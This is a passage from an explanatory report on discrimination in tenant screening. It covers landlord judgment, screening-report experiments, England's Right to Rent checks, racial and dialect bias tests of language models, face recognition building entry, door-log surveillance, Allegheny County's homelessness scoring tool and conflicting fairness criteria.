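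Landlords with a few properties relied more on what the researchers call a "gut proxy". They met applicants in person and noticed how they dressed, how quickly they returned paperwork and how they treated their children. Some visited the applicant's current home, especially in Baltimore and Cleveland. Many of these landlords thought credit scores were useless for distinguishing between low-income applicants. They may be right, since nearly all of these applicants have low scores.

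A home visit can also provide evidence about how someone looks after an apartment. But the landlord sees everything else, including the furniture, the relatives and the neighborhood, and has no fixed standard for judging it. Landlords in the study scrutinized women and people of color more closely, according to Garboden, and applicants did better if they could act in ways that defied the stereotype, which a white applicant in the same sweatshirt might not have needed to do.

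Garboden thinks algorithms do better than gut feelings when applicants of different races have the same finances. But he objects that applicants' finances often differ, partly because of past discrimination, and that neither method can account for this. He and his colleagues also found that some landlords who specialized in voucher holders cared much less about credit, because the government paid most of the rent. This financial incentive seems to have weakened the stereotype, which an appeal to fairness might not have done. Rosen said most landlords prioritized paying the mortgage over avoiding bias.

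For *We Go Totally Subjective*, Reosti (2020) interviewed 46 people in Seattle, including independent landlords, property managers, industry representatives and renters with damaged records. The city had passed several laws to limit landlords' discretion, but a severe housing shortage let landlords remain selective. A landlord with enough applicants for each apartment can nearly always find a lawful reason to prefer someone else.

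*Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) draws on Reosti's earlier interviews with landlords, most of whom expressed no racist intentions. They wanted to keep as much discretion as possible, but also wanted the screening company to save them the work of deciding. Rejected applicants often heard only that someone else was better qualified, and had no way to check whether that was true.

Interviews show how landlords reason, but not how often they discriminate. People also tend to describe their own motives favorably, so the landlords' accounts of their methods are more convincing than their accounts of their attitudes to race.

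### How landlords read a screening report

So also ran an experiment on over-reliance. He recruited 209 self-described landlords through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each judged 25 invented screening reports and could accept the applicant, reject them, or accept them with a security deposit of up to three months' rent. All the applicants had "fair" credit, and the reports left out their names.

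Five reports had no eviction or criminal record. Ten had a record that called for a closer look, such as a dismissed eviction case or an arrest with no conviction, and ten had a serious one, such as an eviction judgment or a felony conviction. Each landlord saw reports in one of three formats. The first showed only that a record existed, the second gave the details, and the third showed a risk rating of low, medium or high, with the details behind a link.

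So reports odds, which convert to these acceptance rates:

| Applicant's record | Record only | Details, no rating | Risk rating, details behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Needs a closer look | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| Serious | 73% | 60% | 39% |

The middle row applies to Angela, whose case a court dismissed. Giving landlords the details of such records made almost no difference, while a "medium" rating reduced acceptances. Landlords who accepted an applicant with that rating also added about a third of a month's rent to the deposit.

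So concludes that landlords treat an eviction filing like an eviction. When he looked at eviction records alone, landlords who saw the details accepted 74 percent of applicants with a filing, dismissal or settlement and 68 percent of those with a judgment, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. About half of those who explained their approach said they had a blanket policy on evictions. Landlords were more careful with criminal records, and 60 percent said they considered details such as the charge or the date.

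Part of this may have explanations other than over-reliance. Some of the filings had no recorded outcome, so the details gave landlords no reason to be less concerned. The rated format also differed from the detailed one in two ways, since it added a rating and made landlords click to see the record. And rejecting someone because a report correctly labels their record serious isn't over-reliance. The best evidence of over-reliance is the drop for medium ratings, since those records most needed reading.

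The experiment doesn't test for racial prejudice, because the landlords didn't know anyone's race. But Black renters face more eviction filings, so landlords who treat every filing as an eviction will hurt them more. The findings apply mainly to small landlords, since 87 percent of the participants managed ten units or fewer. The landlords also weren't renting out real apartments. With their own money at stake, they might read more carefully, or they might be more frightened by the word "medium".

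### England's Right to Rent checks

England's right-to-rent rule can lead landlords to rely on names and appearance, even though it applies to every applicant and doesn't mention race. Since 2016, landlords throughout the country have had to check that adult tenants have the right to rent, which depends on nationality and immigration status. A landlord who gets the check wrong can face a large fine, and one who knowingly lets a home to someone without the right can go to prison.

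A British citizen without a passport can prove their right to rent with other documents, such as a birth certificate and a driving license. But many landlords don't know which documents are accepted, and a passport is simpler to check. A landlord with plenty of applicants may skip anyone whose papers look complicated, and may use a surname or an accent to guess who that will be. This is statistical discrimination, and the landlord risks a fine only for wrongly accepting a tenant, not for wrongly rejecting one.

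The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that opposes the scheme, tested this with invented applicants for its 2017 report *Passport Please*. It found no evidence that landlords favored the applicant with a white British name when both applicants said they had British passports, but landlords did favor the white applicant when neither had a passport. They ignored or turned down 58 percent of inquiries from the ethnic minority British applicant without a passport.

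A gap that appears only when applicants lack a passport suggests that the checks themselves were changing landlords' behavior. Landlords who simply disliked ethnic minorities should have turned them away whether or not they had a passport.

In March 2019, the High Court agreed that the scheme caused landlords to discriminate when they otherwise would not have, and ruled that it violated human rights law. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2020. It accepted that the scheme led some landlords to discriminate, but held that the public interest in controlling immigration justified the scheme and that landlords could follow the rules without discriminating.

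Many of the checks are now digital. Most foreign nationals give the landlord a code, which the landlord enters on a government website to see whether the person can rent. This should help people with unfamiliar visas, because the landlord no longer has to interpret them. British and Irish citizens with a valid passport can use a certified identity company, which may compare the passport photo with a selfie, but a British citizen without a passport still has to rely on paper documents. The check also comes after the landlord has decided whom to answer, so it can't help someone who never got a viewing.

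### When a language model knows the applicant's race

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns which words tend to follow others from a large amount of text. Developers then train it further to give helpful and inoffensive answers. Unlike a typical screening score, it can judge anything an applicant writes, such as an email about the heating. Property companies already use these models in leasing chatbots, but there is no reliable count of how many landlords use them to rate applicants.

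Researchers test language models much as they test landlords. Fair housing groups have long sent matched testers of different races to the same agent, a method that *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) traces through fair housing enforcement and social science. A landlord would notice a nearly identical second application, but a researcher can submit an application to a model, change one word and submit it again. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times if necessary, which matters because a model can give different answers to the same question.

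The simplest test is to state the applicant's race. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for a wide range of hypothetical decisions and found that its Claude 2 model tended to favor women and non-white people. Newer models behave similarly. For *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (October 2026), Chupilkin asked 18 models to rate applications for a $1,500 apartment from 0 to 100. Every applicant had a $60,000 income, a credit score of 680, good references and no missed rent in five years. They differed only in gender, race, age, citizenship and education.

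All 18 models rated Black applicants higher on average than white applicants, with a mean gap of 1.62 points. White men without degrees received the lowest average rating of any combination of race, gender and education, at 86.6, 3.6 points below Black women with degrees. These gaps wouldn't matter to a landlord who accepts everyone rated above 70, but they could matter if two applicants want the same apartment. Rating someone lower for being white is also racial discrimination.

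The test doesn't show that models will favor Black renters in practice. Rental applications don't usually describe the applicant as "a young Black woman". The applicant in the test was also strong, and bias may be worse for weaker ones. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, found the largest racial gaps among applicants with lower credit scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals. Nobody seems to have run the rental test on an applicant like Angela, with an old filing.

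Racial bias also varies among newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on job applications. An OpenAI model from 2023 favored white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favored Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Updating the model in a landlord's screening software could therefore change which race it favors.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the favorable ratings. They asked 11 models and about 500 people per task to judge the same invented situations. In one, a German landlord decides whether to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated transgender applicants lower, while most models trained to follow instructions did not, and some rated them higher. That task didn't vary race, but in an American hiring task, two of the three model families favored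 Black applicants.

The researchers then asked the models questions about two people without giving enough information to answer them. The models tended to choose the stereotypical answer. Weeber and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to respond kindly when a group is named, without removing the underlying associations, but they didn't examine the training. The models showed weak stereotypes about race and considerably stronger ones about poverty. A model that rates poor applicants lower would still reject Black applicants more often, because Black renters have less money on average.

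### Names, dialects and addresses

Real applications reveal race indirectly, so tests that change a name, writing style or address are closer to what a landlord's software would receive.

The most careful recent test of names in housing, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), found almost no difference in the apartments language models recommended. Lo invented 150 New York renters, gave three models a list of 120 real apartments for each renter, and asked them to recommend the best ones. Lo changed only the renter's name or whether they mentioned a voucher, then compared the rent, commute and quality of the recommendations. Of 48 comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. The exception slightly favored voucher holders, and Lo treats it as something to check again rather than a finding. The models' answers varied more when Lo repeated the same request than when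 Lo changed the renter's identity.

This is reassuring, but the models were choosing homes for renters rather than screening applicants for landlords, and they had a fixed list to choose from. The results were worse when models could suggest neighborhoods freely. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 and found that it directed minority home seekers toward areas with fewer opportunities. A model with less information may rely more on stereotypes, as a landlord might.

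Names can still affect models in other tasks. *MortarBench* (2026) asked seven models which deposits in a bank statement might have come from abroad. The models flagged deposits from people with English names 15.7 percent of the time. For invented companies, translating the name out of English raised the rate by about 65 percentage points. The question's wording encouraged guessing, and a foreign name is some evidence of a foreign deposit. But a landlord who asked a model which applicants might need an immigration check could get similar guesses, and many of the applicants flagged would be citizens.

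In 1999, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh had one man telephone the same landlords in Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used the African American or Chicano dialect than when he used the standard one. Because one person made all the calls, differences between speakers couldn't explain the result.

Hofmann and colleagues tested language models the same way in 2024. They paired sentences in African American English with Standard American English sentences that meant the same thing, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than those people had expressed about Black Americans in any survey since the 1930s. When the researchers named the race instead, the associations were much more positive. Training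 on human feedback widened this gap, because it improved the models' statements about Black people without changing their responses to the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested this on tenant screening. They put 260 sentences, each written in four kinds of English, into a prompt in which a landlord assesses the writer, and gave it to ten models. For each adjective, they calculated:

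q = score in the dialect − score in Standard American English

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would use that adjective, adjusted for the adjective's length. A q of zero means the dialect made no difference, and a q of −0.22 means the model was about 20 percent less likely to use the word.

For African American English, the average q in the tenant screening prompt was +0.03 for negative adjectives and −0.22 for positive ones. So the models were hardly more likely to use negative adjectives overall, although a few became more likely, including "unstable", "shady" and "irresponsible". The larger average effect was that the models were less likely to call the writer "trustworthy", "capable" or "reliable", which are qualities landlords look for. An audit that checked only for negative adjectives would not detect this effect.

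But these effects are small. Abdullah and Orji replaced the sentences with trivial details, such as whether the person liked red or blue, and found that the average effect of dialect was only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effect of these details. They reasonably point out that the dialect effects formed recognizable stereotypes and that the models tended to agree with one another. But the researchers measured the probability of words rather than decisions, which is often a poor guide to what a model does in use. They also tested Nigerian English, and the models favored writers of the standard variety and linked Nigerian Pidgin with "corrupt" and "lazy". Both varieties suggest the same nationality, so the models weren't responding to nationality alone.

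An address can have a much larger effect. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real mortgage applications and changed only whether the home was in a mostly minority neighborhood or a matched white one. One model denied 73.5 percent of 1,045 applications from Black borrowers in Georgia when the home was in the minority neighborhood and 63.2 percent when it was in the white one. In Illinois, its denial rates were 80 and 65 percent. Another model's gaps were only one or two points. These were small, freely available models, well behind the best ones, and a mortgage depends on the home's value in a way that a lease doesn't. But every rental application lists a previous address, and a landlord who removed the names before using a model would probably leave it in.

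The indirect evidence varies greatly with the task and the model. It doesn't support a general claim that language models discriminate against Black renters, or justify trusting a model because it passed a test that named the applicant's race.

### Whether discrimination by an algorithm is easier to detect

It is very hard to prove that a particular landlord discriminated. *Discrimination in Evictions* (Greenberg, Gershenson and Desmond, 2016) explains that a landlord usually has a legitimate reason to evict, such as unpaid rent, and great freedom to decide when to act on it. A landlord who discriminates does so in choosing which late payers to evict, and he may not admit to the bias or even be aware of it.

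Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms could make this easier. They accept that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code. But an investigator can run it, change one feature of an applicant and run it again, which is impossible with a person's past decision. An investigator can also look at how the developers built it. If a score rejects more Black applicants, the gap must come from some combination of:

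- the outcome that the developers told the algorithm to predict
- the information that they gave it
- the way the resulting rule uses that information
- real differences between groups in the outcome

Suppose a vendor's model rates Angela as high risk. An investigator with full access to the model could delete her dismissed filing and see how far her score rises. They could also check whether the vendor trained the model on eviction filings or on missed rent. Unlike with a landlord, they could then retrain it on missed rent to see how much of the racial gap remains.

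Kleinberg and colleagues also think algorithms can make better decisions. In a study of bail decisions in New York, some of them estimated that an algorithm could let judges jail 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most. Whether a rental score could do the same depends on how well it predicts, and most of the public evidence on that comes from vendors.

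Their argument depends on developers keeping the training data and other components and making them available for inspection. Without these safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Tenant screening in the United States mostly does not meet this condition. Banks have to disclose their mortgage decisions, but So notes that screening companies have no similar duty. He had to build his experiment from sample reports, some of which journalists had obtained through public records requests.

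Testing from the outside is only a partial substitute, but it works well for leasing chatbots because anyone can message them. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, warns landlords that testers can repeat a conversation many times and keep the transcripts instead of relying on memory. Open Communities, a housing group in Illinois, based a federal lawsuit on a six-month investigation of this kind. According to WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*, the group says it found more than 100 cases in which automated tools turned away people who asked about vouchers. These are allegations, but a court can read the messages, while a leasing agent who said the same thing by phone might have left no evidence.

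A screening score is harder to test this way because it depends on a real person's credit file and court records. A tester can't easily create an applicant identical to Angela but without an eviction filing.

A name test would also miss any bias in the records. A score that never receives Angela's name will always pass, even if it rejects her because of an eviction filing that a white tenant in the same position might not have received. To check the records for bias, an investigator needs the training data and the outcome recorded in it.

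Many decisions involve both a person and an algorithm. Most of the California landlords in TechEquity's survey said they reviewed each score or recommendation themselves. That review could help Angela if the landlord notices the dismissal, but it could also let a prejudiced landlord make exceptions only for white applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-regulated system would record each time a person overruled the algorithm. An investigator could then compare the applicants who got an exception with those who didn't, but would still have to rely on the landlord to explain why.

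## Decisions about entry, renewal and housing assistance

Landlords keep judging tenants after they move in. If a landlord accepts Angela Brown, a camera at the front door may have to recognize her every evening before she can enter, and the landlord could use the entry log against her when she asks to renew her lease. If she lost the apartment and became homeless, a county agency might score her again to decide how soon to help.

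An entry system only has to confirm that a person is the tenant, while a manager deciding on a renewal wants to know whether the tenant kept the rules. A homelessness agency wants to know who needs housing most, so a jail stay that would hurt an applicant with a private landlord can move them up the list. Accuracy at one of these tasks doesn't carry over to the others, so a lock that recognizes a tenant every time provides no evidence that the tenant pays rent.

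### How a door matches a person to a list

An app-based lock checks the digital key on a resident's phone against a list of valid keys, and the manager can cancel a key remotely. Skin color doesn't affect this check, but a resident with a dead phone battery or no smartphone needs another kind of key to get in.

Face recognition works in four steps:

1. A camera photographs the person at the door.
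2. Software turns the face into a list of numbers.
3. It compares those numbers with the ones stored for each resident and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. The door opens if the best score is above a threshold.

A landlord can also use the software to search for people banned from the building, in which case a match triggers an alert.

A *false non-match* means the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, which leaves Angela outside. A *false match* means it treats two different people as the same person, which could let in a stranger or flag Angela's cousin as someone on the ban list. Ewert, a law professor who wants to abolish facial recognition in subsidized housing, warns in *The Dangers of Facial Recognition Technology in Subsidized Housing* that mistaking a visitor for a banned person could put the tenant at risk of eviction.

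Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows this trade-off in a British police system. At a threshold of 45, the software recognized 94 percent of the people it should have and gave 48 false alerts. At 63, it gave no false alerts but recognized only 83 percent. A landlord who sets the threshold high enough to keep out every stranger will also lock out more residents.

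### Whom the software gets wrong

Critics of face recognition in housing often cite very high error rates for women of color. McElroy's *Disruption at the Doorstep* puts them at nearly 40 percent, compared with 1 to 5 percent for white men. These figures are poor evidence of how often a face recognition entry system would fail, because they come from research on software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches a resident to a stored photo.

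*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of false rejections. In the study, 3,991 people in the United States photographed an identity card, took a selfie and submitted both to five commercial products. Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of people on average, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. One product rejected more than 21 percent of Black users, against 15.8 percent of users overall, and was also worse for people with darker skin. Another was unusually accurate for Asian American and Pacific Islander users. Two products showed no significant difference by race, skin tone, sex or age. These rates include every kind of failure, such as a blurry photo of the card, so they don't measure face matching alone.

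The British test is closer to a door camera because it filmed people walking past. The National Physical Laboratory used video of 401 volunteers in London and Cardiff and searched for their faces in a list of about 180,000.

| Group | Correctly recognized (threshold 55) | False alerts (threshold 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 88% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 94% | 3.1% |
| Asian women | 89% | 4.3% |
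| Asian men | 92% | 2.0% |
| White women | 89% | 0.2% |
| White men | 86% | 0.4% |

Police have used the threshold of 55. The differences in recognition at that setting were not statistically significant. Recognition rates also did not differ significantly by age, ranging from 87 percent for people aged 12 to 20 to 92 percent for those aged 30 to 41. At the much looser threshold of 40, the differences in false alerts were significant by ethnicity, sex and age.

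Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a second study of the same software, in which University of Cambridge researchers also found that it recognized Black men best, this time by a statistically significant margin. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, the Cambridge researchers found that the software recognized only slightly more than half of the people on the list. Essex Police says neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentified anyone. That is fair for thresholds of 55 and above, but the National Physical Laboratory did find significant differences at 50 and below.

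Apartment buildings have much shorter lists, which makes false alerts rarer. With 1,800 faces on the list, the laboratory would expect about one false alert for every 1,000 times a Black woman walked past, even at the loosest setting in the table. However, the laboratory's list had equal numbers of Black, Asian and white faces. In a building where nearly everyone is Black, the software would compare a Black visitor mostly with other Black people, so false alerts would probably be more common than the laboratory estimated.

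In the newest evidence, the largest differences are also in false matches. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight systems on computer-generated faces and checked the results on photos of real people. With passport photos, the groups hardly differed. With simulated security camera footage, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while European faces had almost none. Women had 1.4 times the rate of men, and people aged 60 to 74 had twice the average. The more accurate systems were not fairer. The size of the gap depended on which program generated the faces, but white people also had the fewest false matches in the real photos.

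False non-matches and false matches have different causes. *FRTE Demographics*, from the U.S. government's measurement institute, NIST, explains that false non-matches depend heavily on picture quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a fixed camera can photograph a very tall or short person at a bad angle, but a landlord can fix both problems. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, because the software may give higher similarity scores to people from groups that were scarce in its training data.

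These tests suggest that some face recognition products, but not all, lock out Black residents more often than other residents. There is stronger evidence that women and people of color get more false matches. None of the tests took place at the door of an apartment building, where residents look at the camera but the light changes through the day.

Even a modest failure rate would be annoying at home. If the software missed Angela 10 percent of the time and she came home twice a day, it would fail her about three times every two weeks. She could try again, but the same bad lighting may cause the same error. Tenants at Knickerbocker Village, a large affordable housing complex in Manhattan that installed face recognition in 2013, described dancing in front of the camera to make the door open.

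### Atlantic Plaza Towers

In 2018, Nelson Management told tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex of 718 apartments in Brooklyn, that it planned to replace their key fobs with face recognition. Most of the tenants were Black. The complex already had cameras, and tenants had to provide a photo to get a fob. The company said the new system would keep keys away from "the wrong people" and let residents enter without touching anything.

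That October, five tenants, all Black women, stood in the lobby to tell their neighbors about the plan. Management then notified them that its cameras had recorded them, and wrongly told them that their "loitering" was illegal. According to McElroy, a later announcement listed every tenant's name and apartment number. McElroy is an academic and housing activist who worked with some of the tenants, so she is not a neutral source, but tenants described these events at a City Council hearing in 2019.

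Brooklyn Legal Services, a nonprofit representing the tenants, filed an objection with the state housing agency, and the landlord eventually dropped its plan to install the system. In *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (McElroy, 2023), the organizer Tranae Moran says tenants believed the landlord wanted to attract a different kind of tenant. They also feared it would use the system to catch them in petty lease violations. Because the landlord dropped the plan, nobody found out whether they were right.

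New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act, passed in 2021, covers building entry systems that use fobs, apps or face recognition. Landlords need a tenant's consent to collect the data, must generally delete entry records within 90 days, and may not track when tenants and their guests come and go in order to harass or evict them. The law doesn't ban face recognition. Representative Yvette Clarke's federal bill, the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, would have banned it in public housing, but Congress did not pass it.

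Landlords still install facial recognition systems. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes a 42-story tower in Manhattan's Financial District that advertises "effortless" entry by face. A bill to ban the technology in the city's private residences was still before the City Council in August 2026. *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, from the campaign Ban the Scan, also lists a state bill that would ban landlords from using it.

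The landlord's reasons at Atlantic Plaza were sensible in general but weaker in that building, where tenants already had fobs. A lost metal key is dangerous because anyone who finds it can get in until the landlord changes the lock, but a manager can cancel a lost fob in seconds. Face recognition has one clear advantage over fobs, since residents can't lend their faces. But tenants often have good reasons to lend a fob, such as letting in a home health aide. A face lock also doesn't stop an intruder from following a resident through the door, and residents it locks out have to ask someone to let them in. To show that face locks improve safety, a landlord could compare crime in buildings that have them with crime in similar buildings that use fobs.

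Some renters want this technology. A survey by ButterflyMX, which sells building entry systems, found that security features attracted tenants more than conveniences such as parking. McElroy objects that such surveys reflect the preferences of people who can pay for amenities. Ewert distinguishes surveillance that people buy because they like it from surveillance imposed on them. A tenant in the Manhattan tower chose a building that advertised face recognition, while a rent-stabilized tenant in Brooklyn would have had to accept it or give up a cheap apartment.

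### From a door log to a lease violation

A camera or electronic lock records many things a manager would otherwise never learn. Suppose Angela's lease limits a guest to 14 nights a year, and her sister stays for 16 while recovering from surgery.

1. Angela lends her sister a fob, and the lock records each time she uses it.
2. Software flags the fob because someone used it late at night and again the next morning on 16 occasions.
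3. The manager checks the video and sends Angela a notice of a lease violation.
4. The notice stays in her file, and a second one makes her a repeat offender.

The last step matters because public housing agencies can end a tenancy for "serious or repeated" lease violations, and so can landlords of voucher holders under federal rules. Letting a sister stay two extra nights is not a serious violation, but a system that records every small breach can make it easy to show that a tenant has repeated one.

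The Washington Post reported in a 2023 investigation, featured in the Algorithmic Justice League's *AI and Housing*, that housing officials in New Bedford, Massachusetts, used software to search recorded video for movement near the doors of tenants suspected of breaking overnight guest rules. GateGuard, an entry system with face recognition, was in about 1,000 New York buildings by 2019. Its founder says it can keep out illegal subletters.

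Heavier monitoring puts more violations on record even if tenants behave the same:

recorded violations = actual violations × share that the landlord detects

Two buildings might each have 200 tenants, 40 of whom break the guest rule in a year. If the manager of the first notices 5 percent of these violations and a door log in the second catches half, the first building will have two violations on record and the second will have 20. Even if only 20 tenants in the second building had broken the rule, it would have ten on record, five times as many as the first. If most tenants in the first building are white and most in the second are Black, their files will show a large racial gap that comes entirely from the door log.

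It isn't clear how often this happens. Atlantic Plaza's tenants are mostly Black and about 70 percent of Knickerbocker Village's are Asian, but wealthier buildings, such as the luxury tower, have face recognition too. In 2019, New York City agencies told the City Council that they didn't know which residential buildings used it, and GateGuard's founder refused to disclose its locations. Without a list of buildings, researchers can't compare monitoring by race or test whether monitoring leads to more recorded violations.

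Within one building, landlords can reasonably argue that a recorded violation is still a violation, since neighbors may suffer if an apartment is overcrowded or someone sells drugs from it. Logs can also be fairer than reports from a superintendent who reports only the tenants he dislikes, and they can show that a tenant accused of making noise was out when it started. But this argument doesn't justify comparing tenants from different buildings by their number of violations, as a later landlord or a screening score might do.

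### Renewal, transfer and the right to return

Recorded violations matter most when a tenant needs the landlord's agreement. In much of the United States, a private landlord can decline to renew a lease without giving a reason, so Angela might never learn that she lost the apartment because of the door log. Tenants who ask for a transfer usually do get a list of conditions, as in Toronto and Ottawa.

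From the 1990s, the federal HOPE VI program paid housing agencies to demolish run-down public housing, whose residents were mostly Black, and replace it with mixed-income developments. Many agencies let former residents return only if they were "lease-compliant". In Chicago, this meant roughly that they had paid their rent and utilities, or were keeping to a repayment plan, and had not otherwise broken the lease. Some of the new developments added their own tests, such as minimum working hours, credit checks and drug tests, so a family could meet every obligation of its old lease and still not qualify for the new building.

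Few residents returned in the early years. The Urban Institute, a research organization, followed 887 households from five HOPE VI sites, and by 2005 only 5 percent lived in the rebuilt housing. In 2003, GAO reported that agencies expected 46 percent of original residents across all HOPE VI sites to return.

The 5 percent figure doesn't show how many people failed a test, because some sites were unfinished in 2005, the new developments often had fewer public housing units, and many families had settled elsewhere with a voucher and didn't want to move again. To find that number, researchers would have to know how many families applied to return and what reasons agencies gave for rejecting them.

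Agencies argued that strict tests would protect the new developments from the crime and neglect that had ruined the old ones. The concern was reasonable, since many residents had suffered from both, but a credit check is a poor way to identify a violent neighbor. Agencies also had years of direct experience with these tenants, so they needed indirect evidence less than a landlord meeting a stranger does. The Rental Assistance Demonstration, a newer federal program for renovating public housing, gives residents a right to return and doesn't let agencies screen them again.

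### Ranking people who need housing

Agencies that help homeless people have far fewer places than applicants. To receive federal money, they must use an assessment tool to decide who is most vulnerable. A high score helps the applicant, unlike a high risk rating from a private screening company.

The most common tool has been the VI-SPDAT, an interview that asks about drug use, risky behavior, mental health and other such topics. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the interview took about 45 minutes, and former clients worried that it could retraumatize people. The county found in 2018 that the scores didn't significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Other researchers had criticized the tool as racially biased.

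In 2020, the county replaced it with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which uses existing government records. Three machine learning models estimate the chance that, within a year, a person will:

- go to jail
- stay in a hospital for a mental health or substance use problem, paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes)
- visit an emergency room at least four times, also paid for by Medicaid

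The models use records from jails, courts, health care, child welfare and homeless services, but not race. The county combines the three results into a score from 1 to 10. If the county has too little data on someone, staff ask a shorter set of interview questions, called the Alt-AHA, and use the higher of the two scores.

Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied whether the change reduced racial disparities. They examined 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the change. They ran the new models on the older cases so they could compare people from both periods using the same score. They counted a person as served if a housing provider enrolled them in a program, which doesn't necessarily mean the person got a home. They used regressions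 to account for factors such as age, disability, veteran status and chronic homelessness.

| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score (1–16) | 7.5 | 8.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Average AHA score (1–10) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Ranked by the Alt-AHA interview | n/a | n/a | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Served | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Under the old tool, Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to be served. The disparity came from Black people's lower scores. The new tool gave both groups similar scores, and staff followed them, but Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced the disparity. The gap in service was 3.1 percentage points before the change and 3.8 points after it.

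Much of the racial gap in who was served arose because some people were ranked by an interview instead of the AHA. White people more often had thin county records, sometimes because they hadn't lived there consistently, so they were about twice as likely to get the interview. The higher of the two scores counted, so the interview could raise a person's rank but never lower it. Providers served 30.0 percent of the white people ranked by interview and 15.4 percent of the Black people ranked that way. The study's figures imply that the gap among everyone else was only one or two percentage points.

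The score was also only one part of the decision, so two people with the same score could have different chances of getting help. Some programs are reserved for people who are chronically homeless or disabled, and white applicants more often met those conditions, although Black applicants were more often veterans. The county also removes people from the waiting list if it can't reach them for an update every 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach program.

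The study doesn't rule out that the new tool affected the disparity. Among people with the highest AHA scores, white people had been served more often before the change. That gap seemed to close afterward, but the regression estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. Only 399 people had the interview, and once Cheng and colleagues accounted for eligibility, the racial gap in that group was no longer statistically significant. The pandemic also changed housing services at about the time the tool was introduced.

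The researchers had some conflicts of interest. One led the development of the AHA, another had worked part-time for the county, and all had evaluated county tools before. The county could comment on the paper but couldn't block it. The disappointing result for the tool is more credible because the researchers had reason to hope it worked.

The county has a good reason to rank people, because even after the change it served only about one in five of those assessed. Whether the new ranking is better depends on how well jail stays and hospital visits measure need. Someone who avoids the emergency room, or whom the police rarely stop, may look less vulnerable than they are. Heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could even raise Black applicants' scores, so an arrest that leads a private landlord to reject someone might help them get housing through the county.

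## Fairness criteria and why they conflict

A screening rule can be fair by one reasonable definition and unfair by another, even if every record behind it is accurate. Landlords mostly want a score to mean the same thing for every applicant. Tenants care more about how often a rule turns away people who would have paid. Computer scientists have written these and several other criteria as formulas and proved that a landlord usually can't satisfy them all at once.

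In a hypothetical example, 800 people from group A and 800 from group B apply for apartments, and the landlord accepts everyone who passes a screening test. "Reliable" applicants are those who would keep to the lease. Assume for now that somebody knows who they are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 800 |
| Pass | 700 | 500 |
| Pass and are reliable | 665 (95%) | 475 (95%) |
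| Fail | 100 | 300 |
| Fail but are reliable | 55 (55%) | 165 (55%) |
| All reliable applicants | 720 | 640 |

The base rate, or share of applicants who are reliable, is 90 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. In the formulas below, P(accepted | A) means the share of group A that the landlord accepts, and P(accepted | reliable, A) means the share of group A's *reliable* applicants that the landlord accepts.

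### Equal selection rates

The simplest criterion requires the landlord to accept the same share of each group:

P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B)

The selection rates here are 87.5 percent and 62.5 percent, so the rule fails. Auditors usually allow some difference, and measure it with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

For group B, the ratio is 62.5 ÷ 87.5, or 0.71. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring test has an adverse impact. The rule is a guideline for employment, not housing, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has itself called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic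 Discrimination*). The EEOC has since proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule (Maurer, 2026, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*).

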